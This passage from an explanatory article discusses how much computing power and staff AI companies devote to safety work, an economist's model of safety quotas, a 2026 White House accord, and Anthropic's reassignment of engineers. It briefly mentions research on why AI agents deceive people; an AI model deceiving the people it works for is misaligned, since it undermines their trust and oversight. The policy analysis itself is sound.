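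### What companies have reassigned so far

Companies have made few commitments that outsiders could check. In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years. Anthropic has estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research computing in one week of 2026. Gan points out that this estimate relies on best-effort labels and that Anthropic plans its computing as a whole, not by individual task. A regulator that required companies to devote a certain share of computing to safety would first need them to keep better records of how they use it.

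A regulator would also need to decide what counts as safety research. Some safety research also makes models more capable, and a company under a quota would have good reason to choose that kind. In Gan's model, this overlap reduces the delay and the cost to customers, so a regulator who knew about it could require more safety work within the same limits.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to internal controls and independent audits but doesn't specify how much computing power they must devote to safety or limit how fast they develop AI. Gan concludes that audits could reduce risk by improving safety work, but that the accord won't slow the companies down, because each still gains as much as before from going faster.

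The clearest case of a company moving people is Anthropic, which said in August 2026 that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The move followed incidents, and no law required it. It suggests that managers can redirect a large group quickly, without waiting for each person to choose a new career. But the engineers came from product work, so the move doesn't show that capability research lost anyone. Security, reliability and privacy work is also closer to ordinary engineering than research on why agents deceive people, so product engineers may need much less retraining for it.
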